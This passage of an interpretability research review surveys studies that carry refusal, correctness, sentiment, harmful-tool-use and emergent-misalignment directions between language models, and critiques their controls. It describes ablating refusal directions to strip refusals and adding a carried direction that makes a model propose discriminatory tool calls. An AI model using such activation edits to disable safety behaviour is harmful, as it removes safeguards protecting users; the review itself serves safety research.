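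Later studies tested larger models within a family. In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) found a direction in Qwen3 1.7B that makes a reasoning model less likely to recheck its work, and applied it to Qwen3 models with up to 235 billion parameters. After Vitenko tuned its strength for each model, the direction shortened answers to ordinary maths questions by 30% to 35%. It also lowered accuracy on competition problems by 3 to 7 percentage points at every model size.

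Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, transferred directions for harmful tool use from 8B or 9B models to larger versions with up to 70B parameters. They fitted the maps between models only on benign tool-use prompts. In one example, Ministral 3 14B refused to filter out job applicants who had attended public schools or lived in poor areas. When they added the direction from the 8B model, the 14B model proposed a tool call to filter out those applicants. Subtracting such a direction is meant to reduce harmful tool use.

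### Which layers to connect

A researcher also has to decide which layer of the source model corresponds to which layer of the target model. Researchers usually match layers by relative depth. Bonás and colleagues instead chose the layer in each model where a probe best predicted harmful tool calls. For Llama 3.1, this paired layer 26 of 32 in the 8B model with layer 78 of 80 in the 70B model. Matching by relative depth would have paired it with about layer 65.

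In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) predict each target layer from a learned weighted mix of all the source layers. A small network sets the weights separately for each prompt, and a single map, shared by all the layers, converts the mix into the target's coordinates. They trained the method on 42 source-target pairs among seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The weights were mostly near the source layer at the same relative depth as the target layer, but they were spread over a band of neighbouring layers. When the two models had different numbers of layers, the best match in the middle of the network was also no longer at the same relative depth.

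To see whether this helps in practice, they took probes that detect false answers to trivia questions and applied them to activations mapped from another model. The scores are AUROC, for which guessing gives 0.5:

| Source and target | Relative depth | Learned mix of layers |
|---|---|---|
| Similar size | 0.646 | 0.683 |
| Larger to smaller | 0.654 | 0.658 |
| Smaller to larger | 0.664 | 0.693 |

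The learned mix did better in every group, but by at most four points. It also suppressed refusals better than the alternatives on three sets of harmful prompts. Relative depth is still a sensible default for transferring one direction between two layers, and the next study got close to native performance with it.

### A test on 110 pairs of models

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, tested transfer between 11 chat models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Phi families. The models have between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters, and using each one as a source for every other gives 110 pairs. They carried three tools:

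- **Refusal direction.** This is the difference of means between 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. Adding it makes a model refuse harmless requests, and they counted refusals on 64 new ones.
- **Correctness direction.** They averaged the activation for the correct answer minus the activations for the incorrect ones over 50 labelled questions. The direction then scores the candidate answers to new questions from ARC (school science) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions).
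- **Sentiment probe.** This is the difference of means between 50 positive and 50 negative film reviews.

For each pair, they fitted several ridge maps that differed only in their training prompts. The "general" map used 5,400 ordinary questions from nine domains. Others added unlabelled prompts like those the tool works on: harmful and harmless instructions for refusal, questions with candidate answers for correctness, and reviews for sentiment. One map used only GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems.

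They compared each carried tool with the target's native tool, using a measure called recovery:

```
recovery = (carried − none) / (native − none)
```

Each term is a measured effect, such as the share of harmless prompts refused. If a model refuses 2% of them without steering, 82% with its native direction and 42% with a carried one, recovery is 40/80, or 50%. For correctness, "none" is the model's accuracy when it picks the answer to which it assigns the highest probability. Recovery is negative if the carried tool does worse than this baseline.

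| Prompts used to fit the map | Refusal recovery | ARC recovery | TruthfulQA recovery | Sentiment accuracy (native: 89.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 54% | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| General plus prompts like the tool's | 102% | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| General plus similar prompts from other datasets | 88% | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
| GSM8K only | 2% | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
| Control: random source direction, general map | 0% | −149% | −3% | 47.5% |

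For refusal, adding only 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts to the general questions raised average recovery from 54% to 102%. Armstrong and colleagues repeated this with five random draws of prompts for each pair. Of the 500 runs, 97% recovered at least 80%, and the worst recovered 44%.

In one example, a refusal direction carried from Qwen2.5 7B to Llama 3.1 70B through the general map didn't stop Llama from answering a request to name three jobs in computer programming. When the map included harmful and harmless prompts, Llama replied that it couldn't help with that information, as it did with its native direction.

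A recovery figure above 100% doesn't mean the carried directions were better than the native ones. The figure is for one strength per target, and the carried directions were built from activations rescaled to length 1, while the native ones were built from raw activations. Over the whole range of strengths, recovery was 95% with the extra prompts and 67% with the general map. Native directions built from rescaled activations scored 96%, so the directions carried with the extra prompts did about as well as they could have.

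Random directions and random source directions passed through the map recovered at most 1% of the refusal effect, so the effect doesn't come from pushing the model hard or from the map itself. Armstrong and colleagues note that a misalignment direction Syed carried between families failed this test, because random directions changed behaviour about as much. However, Armstrong and colleagues' own controls were all random. They didn't test a direction built for a related behaviour, the kind of control that Luo and colleagues found hardest to beat within a single model.

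Family and size made little difference once the map included the right prompts. Refusal recovery averaged 102% both within and across families. A direction from Llama 3.2 1B reached 101% in Llama 3.1 70B, and one from the 70B model reached 96% in the 1B model. ARC was the exception. Directions from the two smallest source models often transferred poorly, while those from every larger source model recovered at least 86%. Correctness and sentiment tools also transferred between chat models and base models, which have had no chat training. Recovery was 93% to 101% for TruthfulQA and sentiment, and 61% to 92% for ARC.

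Removing refusal was harder than adding it. When Armstrong and colleagues ablated a single carried direction at every layer, recovery was only 82%, even with the extra prompts. A direction found at one layer doesn't match the others perfectly, so they fitted a separate map and carried a separate direction for each layer. The model then refused 9% of harmful prompts, compared with 8% when they used native directions found layer by layer. Carried directions can therefore remove a model's refusals about as well as native ones. This adds little risk, because anyone able to insert a carried direction could also find the native one.

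### Coverage: what the map has and hasn't seen

The evidence suggests that the general map failed because it lacked the necessary data, not because the relationship between the two models is too complicated for a linear map. A more flexible, non-linear map fitted on the same general questions also recovered 54% of refusal steering.

Ridge regression explains why. The training prompts spread the source's activations out a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others. Where they vary a lot, the regression can see how the target responds. Where they barely vary, it has little to go on, and the penalty pulls the map towards zero. For each of the main directions of variation, the map keeps this share of a vector's component:

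`s / (s + λ)`

Here s is the total squared variation of the training activations along that direction. Armstrong and colleagues define the coverage score c as the tool's length after this shrinkage divided by its original length. A score of 1 means the training prompts cover the tool completely, and 0 means their activations never vary along it.

Suppose two models have two-dimensional residual streams with identical coordinates, so a perfect map between them would leave every vector unchanged. The training prompts vary widely along the first axis and hardly at all along the second, so the shrinkage factors are 0.99 and 0.1. The tool is the unit vector (0.6, 0.8).

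| | Native tool | Carried tool |
|---|---|---|
| Vector | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.594, 0.08) |
| Length | 1 | 0.60 |
| Angle from the first axis | 53° | 8° |

The coverage score is 0.60, and the carried tool points about 45 degrees away from the native one. Rescaling it to length 1 would restore its strength but leave the direction wrong. If the researcher adds prompts that vary along the second axis, raising that factor from 0.1 to 0.9, the carried tool becomes (0.594, 0.72). Coverage rises to 0.93 and the angular error falls below 3 degrees. The 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts presumably had a similar effect for refusal, since the refusal direction measures a difference between harmful and harmless requests.

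Armstrong and colleagues proved a general version of this. Assume that the target's activations are a linear function of the source's, plus random noise, on both the training prompts and the tool's own prompts. Then, averaging over the noise, the angle θ between the carried and native tools satisfies:

`sin θ ≤ κ √(1 − c²)`

The factor κ is at least 1. It is large when the true relationship between the two models shrinks the tool much more than it shrinks other directions. In the example κ is 1, so the formula gives a maximum error of 53 degrees, and the actual error is 45 degrees.

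The formula sets an upper limit, so low coverage is a warning, not proof that a transfer will fail. If both shrinkage factors in the example were 0.1, coverage would be only 0.1, but the carried tool would still point in exactly the right direction. Coverage is also hard to compare between tools. With the general map, ARC had average coverage of 0.58 and recovery of 16%, while TruthfulQA had average coverage of 0.64 and recovery of 77%.

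Within one tool, coverage correlated well with recovery. Across more than 16,000 runs, the rank correlation was about 0.7 for refusal and for both correctness tests, and 0.45 for sentiment. For refusal, recovery changed sharply with coverage, averaging 99% in runs with coverage of at least 0.95 and 4% in runs below 0.8.

Most of that correlation comes from comparing different maps. When Armstrong and colleagues looked only at the general map, coverage didn't predict which pairs of models would transfer refusal well (the correlation was −0.05). The target model mattered more, with average recovery ranging from 12% in Qwen2.5 7B to 81% in Gemma 2 2B. A researcher can use the coverage score to decide whether to add prompts, but not to choose a source model.

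One suggested way to choose a source model is to place its mapped activations into the target and measure how much the target's next-token probabilities change. A smaller change indicates a better map. Picking the source with the smallest change for each target raised average refusal recovery from 54% to 67%, while picking the best source in hindsight would have given 80%.

A map trained on prompts about the right topic can still miss the activations a tool reads. The general map's training questions included 600 from ARC, but the map recovered only 16% of the ARC gain. Those prompts contained only questions, whereas the correctness direction is applied to a question followed by a possible answer. By the same logic, someone transferring a probe for agents would want the map's training data to include transcripts with tool calls, as Bonás and colleagues' data did.

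This may also explain why Bello and colleagues succeeded with general text. For the chat versions of Gemma, they mixed real user conversations into the training text, and some of those users probably made harmful requests.

### Why maps seemed to fail across domains

The earlier study by Armstrong and colleagues had reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They mapped activations from five "teacher" models to four smaller "students" and inserted them while the students answered questions. The insertions corrected an average of 25% of the questions that the teacher had answered correctly and the student had not. (This is the best result for each pair over 128 combinations of layers and strengths, so a setting chosen in advance would do worse.)

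The maps didn't carry over from one subject to another. The study measured their accuracy with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions as accurate as using the average activation for that subject, and negative for worse predictions.

| Map fitted on | R² on TruthfulQA | R² on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.34 | −3.83 |
| GSM8K | −1.73 | 0.26 |

The collapse occurred in all 20 pairs. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that verbal and mathematical reasoning occupy separate, perpendicular parts of the activation space.

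The follow-up study supports a simpler explanation, that the maps failed because their training data covered too few kinds of text. Armstrong and colleagues again found that maps fitted on one domain failed on others, with an average R² of 0.48 on their own domain and −1.94 elsewhere. But a single linear map fitted on nine domains together averaged 0.47, which would not have been possible if the domains needed incompatible maps. When they left one domain out of the training data, R² on that domain fell to −0.62, as the low-coverage explanation predicts.

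R² can also understate how well a map carries a direction. A map that gets the average activation of a new domain wrong can have a very negative R², but if it makes the same error on every prompt, the error cancels when the researcher subtracts one mapped average from another. This could partly explain why R² barely correlated (−0.07) with the number of answers the insertions corrected in the earlier study, although those insertions used whole activations rather than directions.

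### When carrying a tool saves work

Transferring a tool from another model is useful only if it takes less effort than building one in the target model. Armstrong and colleagues therefore ran the target model on the prompts they had used for the map, and used them to build native tools with and without labels. The version without labels used the direction along which the activations varied most. The table shows recovery, except for sentiment, where it shows the difference in accuracy from the full native probe.

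| Tool | Prompts | Carried | Built in the target without labels | Built in the target with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 16 of each kind | 103% | 92% | 97% |
| ARC | 200 questions | 88% | −14% | 109% |
| TruthfulQA | 200 questions | 98% | 86% | 101% |
| Sentiment | 10 reviews | −3.6 points | −22.3 points | −12.7 points |
| Sentiment | 256 reviews | +0.8 points | −22.3 points | +1.6 points |

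Transferring a refusal direction from one model to another saves no work. Fitting the map between the models requires prompts sorted into harmful and harmless groups, and those two groups are enough to compute the direction directly in the second model as a difference of means. The transfer is still informative because it shows that the two models represent refusal in corresponding ways.

For correctness and sentiment, the source model's labels can replace labels in the target. Unlabelled ARC questions are useless alone, because the direction along which their activations vary most has little to do with which answer is right, but they become useful when combined with a direction carried over from the source. This saved little labelling in these tests. The carried ARC direction did about as well as one built from 25 labelled questions, and a sentiment probe carried with 50 unlabelled reviews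 was as good as one built from 50 labelled reviews, which someone could label in an afternoon. Carrying a direction would save more work where labels are hard to get, as with examples of a model knowingly lying, but the study didn't test a deception probe.

### What still has to be tuned in the target

Armstrong and colleagues chose the strength and layer for each target model using its native refusal direction, then applied the directions carried over from other models at the same settings. Someone without a native direction would have to search for both settings. The strengths were already scaled to the typical length of the target's residual stream vectors, as recommended in the section on model differences, but the right value still varied from 0.1 in Gemma 2 27B to 0.8 in Llama 3.1 8B.

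Choosing a layer by relative depth also failed once. In most of the models, the native refusal direction worked halfway through. In Qwen2.5 72B, it caused no refusals at a quarter or half of the depth, at any strength, but it caused refusals on every prompt at three quarters. A researcher who tried only the middle layer would wrongly conclude that refusal doesn't transfer to that model.

Armstrong and colleagues did not use four models as targets in some comparisons. On ARC, the native correctness direction lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.2 1B and raised that of Qwen2.5 1.5B by only 4 points, too little to measure recovery against. Mistral 7B refused only 9% of harmful prompts to begin with, so they did not use it as a target for refusal. Gemma 2 27B gave only repetitive answers when they ablated its native direction. They excluded it from the ablation results after the main run; including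 it would have lowered recovery with the extra prompts from 82% to 75%.

The study counted refusals by looking for phrases such as "I cannot", and it ran the two largest models at reduced, 4-bit precision. Its correctness and sentiment tools only read activations, so refusal is the only behaviour it shows a transferred direction can change. All three tools are single directions. Sparse autoencoder features and multi-component circuits may need a different kind of map.

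## When does a direction carried between models fail?

A carried direction can fail by having no effect on the target model. It can also fail by changing the target's behaviour no more than a random vector of the same length does, so the change is no evidence that the two models have anything in common. Armstrong and colleagues saw neither problem with refusal once their map covered the right prompts. Several other studies encountered these problems, often because of the method rather than the models.

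### Four models trained on insecure code

A model fine-tuned to write insecure code may start giving harmful advice or adding unrequested code when it answers unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (Syed, 2026) tested whether an activation direction for it transfers between model families.

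Syed fine-tuned four small models (Ministral 3 3B, Gemma 2 2B, Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B) on the same set of about 6,000 examples of insecure code, and measured the change in behaviour by counting the answers, out of 115, that contained unsolicited code or referred to insecure coding. The count rose from 4 in each original model to between 43 (Gemma) and 76 (Qwen).

For each model, Syed computed the direction by subtracting the original version's mean activation from the fine-tuned version's, at the last layer and the last token of the same 115 prompts. The direction separated the two versions' activations with 99.6% accuracy in all four models, but this figure is probably inflated because Syed tested the direction on the same prompts.

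As a control, Syed fine-tuned Qwen on secure code instead. The resulting direction had an accuracy of 50%, which is chance, and an effect size of 0.0. Syed concludes that the original direction reflects the insecure code and not fine-tuning in general. But an effect size of 0.0 looks suspicious, because fine-tuning should shift activations at least slightly. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* reports that even narrow training leaves visible signs. A script that failed to load the secure-code weights would also produce an effect of zero, so someone should repeat this control before relying on it.

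Steering worked well within each model. Subtracting the direction removed unsolicited code from between 21 and 51 of the 115 answers, depending on the model. In Qwen, Llama and Ministral, random vectors of the same length changed at most 2 answers. In Gemma, one random vector did at least half as well as the real one, but three others did not. On 12 new prompts per model, steering cut the number of answers with unsolicited code from 24 of 48 to 5.

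Syed then fitted a ridge map for each of the 12 ordered pairs of models and used the maps to steer each model with the other models' directions. The table shows how many fewer answers contained code. The diagonal gives the results for each model's own direction.

| Direction from | Into Gemma | Into Qwen | Into Ministral | Into Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 21 (native) | 43 | 20 | 23 |
| Qwen | 0 | 38 (native) | 25 | 46 |
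| Ministral | 0 | 1 | 38 (native) | 13 |
| Llama | 0 | 0 | 0 | 51 (native) |

Six carried directions reduced the count by 13 to 46, but in every case a random vector of the same length achieved at least half the reduction, Syed's threshold for failing the control. Five of the six also failed against a vector chosen to be perpendicular to the carried one. These two controls are almost the same test, because a random vector in a space with more than a thousand dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any given direction. They disagreed only for Gemma to Qwen, which mostly shows how much a result can depend on a single random draw.

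The smallest effect, from Ministral to Llama, may be due to chance. When Syed regenerated the answers from the unsteered fine-tuned models, the counts changed by 5 to 11, and each figure in the table is the best of three steering strengths.

Syed calls Gemma and Qwen donors, because their directions work in other models, and Llama a receiver. Directions from the other models don't work in Gemma. Syed recommends building reference directions in donor models and using them to screen unfamiliar fine-tuned models. But an auditor who has both the original and the fine-tuned model doesn't need a direction from another model, because they can compute the native one with one subtraction and no labels, as Syed did four times.

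### Why did the random vectors work?

Random vectors with the same length as Qwen's own direction changed at most 2 of Qwen's answers, while those with the same length as the direction carried from Gemma removed code from at least 22. The model, layer and prompts were the same, so vector length is the most likely explanation for the difference. The same pattern appeared in Llama and Ministral.

The pattern of which donor models worked also fits this explanation. The table orders the models by how far fine-tuning moved their activations, using Syed's effect sizes: 614 for Gemma, 96 for Qwen, 24 for Ministral and 19 for Llama. Every carried direction that worked went from a model with a larger effect size to one with a smaller one, and every direction that failed went the other way. A vector from Gemma may simply be long enough to have a very strong effect in Llama, while a vector from Llama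 is too short to have much effect in Gemma.

The effect sizes also support this. The direction carried from Gemma had an effect size of 223 in Llama, compared with 19 for the native direction. Syed calls the measure Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two groups by their spread. A true Cohen's d of 223 would leave almost no overlap between the groups, but the carried direction misclassified 13% of activations, so the effect sizes are probably in raw units. If Syed used the same formula for both directions, the carried vector was at least 12 times as long as the native one.

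Syed offers a different explanation, that the target models are sensitive to any disturbance near the misalignment direction. Nobody has tested the two explanations against each other. The test would only require shortening each carried vector to the native length and running the controls again.

The study also differs from the 110-pair study in other ways:

| | Syed | Armstrong and colleagues (refusal) |
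|---|---|---|
| Layer | Last | Middle (three quarters of the way through in one model) |
| Tokens edited | Last prompt token | Every token |
| Prompts used to fit the map | 115 | 5,400, plus prompts like the tool's |
| Ridge penalty | Fixed at 1.0 | Chosen from 11 values by prediction error |
| Activations used to fit the map | Raw | Rescaled to length 1 |
| Length of the carried vector | Whatever the map produces, times a strength | A set share of the target's typical stream norm |
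| Model size | 1B to 3B | 1B to 72B |
| Behaviour | Less unsolicited code | More refusals |

**Model size** is an unlikely explanation. As Armstrong and colleagues summarise it, Agarwal (2026), in *Cross-architecture steering transfer in language models*, found that carried steering vectors work for most concepts in models above about 1.7B parameters but less well in smaller ones. Yet three of Syed's four models also appear in the 110-pair study, where refusal directions carried into the two smallest targets recovered 97% and 102% of the native effect. (According to Pinto, Agarwal measured a win rate at a chosen strength, so the choice of strength may explain some of the disagreement.)

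**Syed fitted the map on only 115 prompts and used the last layer**, which probably made the carried directions inaccurate. Armstrong and colleagues measured how well maps predict activations on new prompts at different depths. With 5,400 training prompts, R² was 0.47 at the middle layer and 0.34 at the last. With 600 prompts spread over the same nine domains, it was 0.27 at the middle layer and 0.03 at the last, hardly better than guessing the average. An inaccurate map explains why Syed's carried direction is no better than a random one, but not why random ones work. By contrast, when Armstrong and colleagues carried refusal directions through a map fitted only on maths questions, the directions did almost nothing.

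**The penalty** could be one source of the mismatch in length. By the shrinkage formula from the previous section, a carried vector keeps s / (s + λ) of its length, where λ is the penalty and s is the variation of the training activations along the vector. If s is 1 in one model, a penalty of 1.0 halves the vector. In a model whose activations are 30 times larger, s is 900 and the vector keeps 99.9% of its length. A fixed penalty on raw activations therefore shrinks directions from Llama more than directions from Gemma. Syed tried only one penalty, so its role in the mismatch is a guess.

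**The edited token** may also matter. No attention takes place after the last layer, so an edit to that layer's output at the last prompt token can directly change only the first token of the answer. A model that opens with code will probably continue with code. Any edit strong enough to change the opening could therefore lower the count, regardless of the edit's direction.

**The behaviour** could contribute in a similar way. A disturbance can easily stop a model from doing something, but it is unlikely to make a model refuse harmless requests in fluent sentences. However, editing a late layer or targeting a behaviour that researchers want to suppress does not guarantee that random vectors will work. Bonás and colleagues edited layer 78 of 80 in Llama 3.1 70B to change how often it proposed harmful tool calls, and random vectors moved the rate by at most 1.63 percentage points in any of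 their three target models.

Vector length is therefore the best available explanation for Syed's failed controls, though it is an inference from the published tables. The experiment is weak evidence that models represent emergent misalignment differently, because the method might have failed even if they represent it the same way.

### When the native direction is a poor standard

A carried direction can look better than it is if the native direction barely works. Suppose a model shows some behaviour in 50% of its answers without steering, 52% with its native direction and 55% with a carried one. The recovery formula from the previous section gives 5/2, or 250% of the native effect. But the native gain is only 2 percentage points, so small random differences can change this ratio greatly. Armstrong and colleagues avoid the problem by using a model as a refusal target only if its native direction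 raises refusals by at least 30 percentage points.

Bonás and colleagues had the same difficulty when they carried directions for harmful tool use from smaller to larger models. The table shows how many percentage points each direction added to the rate of harmful tool calls when the system prompt told the model to refuse unethical requests.

| Target model | Carried direction | Native direction |
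|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | +76.0 | +0.9 |
| Ministral 3 14B | +3.6 | +7.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +27.5 | +76.8 |

The Qwen result doesn't show that the carried direction is 80 times better, because the native direction was found with too little data to be a good baseline. Harmful calls are so rare in the Qwen models that the data for choosing a layer contained only four harmful responses from the 27B model, all to closely related requests. The Llama comparison isn't like for like either, because Bonás and colleagues chose each direction's strength separately, and the native direction's strength ended up twice the carried one's.

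Their controls give a mixed answer on specificity. Random vectors did almost nothing, as noted above. They also built a direction from the same activations after shuffling the labels that recorded which prompts had led to harmful calls. In Llama 3.1 70B this direction raised harmful calls by 46.5 points, more than the carried direction's 27.5. A shuffled direction is still a combination of activations on harmful tool requests, so it can point along the main ways in which those activations vary. In this model, pushing along such a direction seems to be enough to produce harmful calls, whether or not the labels are right. (Shuffled directions can also resemble the real one by chance, the problem Luo and colleagues found in their own controls.)

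The measured size of the effects also depends on which model does the scoring. Language models judged whether each tool call was harmful, and no human checked their judgments. In an audit of Llama 3.1 70B, Claude and Grok disagreed on 59% of 952 candidate responses. Subtracting the carried direction reduced harmful calls according to every judge, but the reduction ranged from 12 to 39 points depending on the judge.

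### Why probes carry over better than steering vectors

Sadeghi and Becker carried both probes and steering vectors between models. The probes kept 81% to 91% of native performance, and the steering vectors kept 44% to 93% of the native effect.

Part of the background is the gap between reading and steering within a single model, described earlier. To measure it, Sadeghi and Becker built a range of directions between a good probe and the difference of means:

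`w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ`

Here Δμ is the difference of means, and Σ describes how activations vary within each class. When λ is very large, w points along Δμ. When λ is small, w gives less weight to directions along which examples of the same class differ a lot, which makes it a better classifier. Like Luo and colleagues, they compared all the directions with side effects on unrelated text held equal.

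In Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, the best probes detected truthfulness and sentiment with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. When used to steer truthfulness, however, the best probe direction shifted the models' preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as the difference of means did. For sentiment, the two steered about equally well. A researcher who wants to steer a second model should therefore carry over the difference of means rather than the best probe direction.

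The difference in transfer between probes and steering vectors may be smaller than it looks. AUROC can't exceed 1, so when the native probe is nearly perfect, a noticeably worse carried probe can still keep most of the native probe's score. On a scale without this ceiling, carried probes kept 65% to 79% of the native separation, which was still more than the steering vectors kept in 9 of 12 comparisons. Probes also transferred better for a third concept, whether the model can answer a question. They kept 89% to 96%, while steering vectors kept 30% to 79% of the native gain in "I don't know" answers where the model would otherwise have guessed.

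Some of the steering loss may come from the maps. Sadeghi and Becker fitted them on neutral text, where R² was 0.48 to 0.70 on new examples. On texts about truthfulness and sentiment, it was 0.13 to 0.47. This is the coverage problem, and they didn't test whether adding suitable prompts would close the gap, as it did for refusal.

Poor coverage could also explain a failure within one model family. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) tested language steering in Gemma 2 2B. For Bulgarian, the native vector had an accuracy of 0.31, and the one carried from Gemma 2 9B had 0.01. For Czech, the figures were 0.42 and 0.02. Languages that are more common in web text transferred better, which is expected if a map learns little about languages that are rare in its training data. Bello and colleagues carried refusal vectors between the same two sizes of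 Gemma without this problem, so the size difference doesn't itself prevent transfer.

### Does a different architecture prevent transfer?

Two studies conclude that transfer depends on architecture, but neither isolates architecture as the cause.

Most language models write one token after another. A masked diffusion language model starts with an answer made entirely of blanks and fills them in over several steps, and every position can use information from the whole text. In *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues (2025) found a refusal direction in one such model, LLaDA 8B, by taking a difference of means. Ablating it at every layer, token and step cut refusals on 100 harmful prompts from 97% to 0%. A direction found with English prompts also cut refusals in Chinese from 97% to 1%.

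They then ablated LLaDA's direction in Llama 3 8B, which generates text from left to right, and saw no measurable change. They conclude that the representation of refusal depends on the architecture. But they describe no map between the two models, and Huang and colleagues showed that copying a vector without one also fails between two ordinary LLaMA models.

One would also expect this result from ablating any unrelated vector. In a stream of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction contains on average 1/4,096 of the activation's squared length, so removing it changes almost nothing. The experiment shows that the two models use different coordinates. Whether a fitted map could carry the direction remains open. Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026), in *Do Models Share Safety Representations?*, attempt a larger transfer, using such a map, fitted on benign data, to carry a safety direction from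 a language model into image and video generators.

Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, carried whole activations between models instead of directions. The study trained a small neural network to take one model's middle-layer activation for a question and predict another model's. It then tested whether, out of 20 candidates, the prediction was closest to the target model's true activation for that question. Guessing would be right 5% of the time.

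The second test replaced the target model's activation at the end of the prompt "Answer:" with the predicted one, and the model then generated 25 tokens. A trial succeeded if the target's representation of this text was closest to the original question. The control inserted the prediction for a different question.

| Source and target | Correct match (chance: 5%) | Success after insertion | Control |
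|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 0.5B to Phi-3 mini | 45% | 23.3% | 0% |
| Qwen2 0.5B to Mistral 7B | 50% | 0% | No clear difference |
| Phi-3 mini to Mistral 7B | 45% | 0% | No clear difference |
| Qwen2 0.5B to FLAN-T5 base | 5% | Not tested | Not tested |

An accurate prediction was therefore not enough to change what Mistral wrote. The one success is also weak evidence. The 23.3% is 7 of 30 trials (corrected p = 0.047), and those trials were 10 questions repeated three times each. Repeated trials on the same question tend to agree, so the real uncertainty is larger than it would be with 30 independent trials.

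The failures in Mistral are also hard to interpret, because the only comparison was with the wrong question's activation. If inserting Mistral's own activation for the right question also had no effect, the problem would be the test, not the map. Phi-3 and Mistral are both decoder-only transformers, so that broad design can't explain why only Phi-3 responded. The Phi-3 model had chat training and the Mistral model didn't, which might matter as much as architecture.

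A direction can also fail between models that share an architecture. In *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, Liu and Sreedhar found that a direction for cognitive biases such as the conjunction fallacy controlled an instruction-tuned model but didn't transfer cleanly to a sibling trained to reason at length. One of their pairs is Llama 3.1 8B and a version of the same model trained on the output of DeepSeek's R1.

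### How to judge a transfer claim

The problems above suggest six checks for anyone running or reading such an experiment.

1. **Build a native direction and confirm that it works.** If it barely changes the target's behaviour, the target can't show whether a carried direction is good. The 30-point minimum that Armstrong and colleagues set for refusal is a reasonable model.

2. **Give the carried vector the native vector's length, then test both at several strengths.** This separates a wrong direction from a wrong dose. Pinto's agent tests show why a single strength isn't enough.

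3. **Use several kinds of control at the same length.** Random vectors are the minimum, with at least five draws. A random source vector passed through the same map tests whether the map itself causes the effect. A direction built from shuffled labels and one for a different behaviour are harder to beat. The precautions that Luo and colleagues took within one model apply here too: report each control's similarity to the carried direction, and match side effects.

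4. **Try to produce the behaviour as well as suppress it.** Damage can suppress a behaviour but is less likely to create one. Checks for coherent text and for performance on unrelated tasks help to detect damage when only suppression is possible.

5. **Test on prompts and tasks that played no part in the method.** Separate sets of prompts should serve to compute the direction, fit the map, choose the strength and measure the result, with closely related prompts kept in the same set. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) shows why a new task is useful as well. It tested steering meant to correct faulty reasoning on rules that the models already handled well, and found that the steering often just biased them towards one answer.

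6. **Repeat everything with new random seeds.** Each repeat should draw new prompts and new controls and measure the unsteered model again, to show how much the results vary by chance. Pairs that share a model aren't independent. When Armstrong and colleagues allowed for this, their confidence intervals became two to three times as wide.

The combination of results determines what a researcher can conclude:

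| Native direction | Carried direction | Controls | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | Little effect | The direction transferred |
| Works | Works | Work about as well | The push changes behaviour, but there is no evidence of transfer |
| Works | Little effect | Little effect | This map failed; try prompts closer to the tool's use, and other layers, before concluding that the models differ |
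| Little effect | Any result | Any result | This target can't settle the question |

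## Do features and circuits found in one model recur in others?

Transferring a refusal direction from one model to another shows that researchers can translate some information between them, but not that the two models are built from the same parts or work in the same way. Researchers make three separate claims about similarity between models, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Control |
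|---|---|---|
| The models represent similar information | A similarity score, or a fitted map, between their activations on the same inputs | Shuffled inputs; untrained models |
| They contain matching features | Pairs of features that respond to the same text and have the same effect when steered | Random pairs; two dictionaries trained on one model |
| They compute an answer by the same steps | Ablating or patching corresponding components changes both models in the same way | Random components |

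*Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) reports patterns that help predict failures across tasks and models, and interventions that support some of these patterns. It cautions that these results do not identify the same circuit in different architectures.

### Do models converge on the same representation?

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis: as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. Their evidence was that similarity scores between language and vision models rise with capability. One common score is centred kernel alignment (CKA):

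`CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)`

X and Y hold the two models' activations on the same inputs, one row per input, with the averages subtracted. CKA is 1 if the two sets differ only by a rotation and an overall change of scale.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that CKA can rise with model size even when two models have nothing in common. Chance similarity grows with the width of the vectors relative to the number of inputs. Deeper models also have more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers usually report the highest-scoring pair. To correct for both effects, Gröger et al. shuffled one model's inputs many times and measured how far the real score exceeded the scores from shuffled inputs. Across 204 vision-language pairs, the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, but a score that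 counts shared nearest neighbours kept its correlation of about 0.85. The more capable models agreed more on which items are most alike, but not on how far apart the items are.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found that this agreement extends beyond close neighbours to the shortest set of links that connects all the items. The agreement weakened as the test required distances to match more strictly.

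*Native Geometry vs. Linear Recoverability* (Hoy, Lutterbach and colleagues, October 2026) distinguishes models that are alike from models that are only easy to translate between. The study used 16 vision models and images of the same objects from two telescope surveys. It counted how many of an object's ten nearest neighbours were the same in both surveys. The overlap averaged 2.2% on the original activations and 4.2% after a ridge map, against 0.3% by chance. The gain from the map grew with model size in all five model families, while the original overlap rose only weakly. The maps also stretched some directions far more than others, so they weren't close to rotations. This is indirect evidence about language models, but it shows why a successful map doesn't imply a shared geometry.

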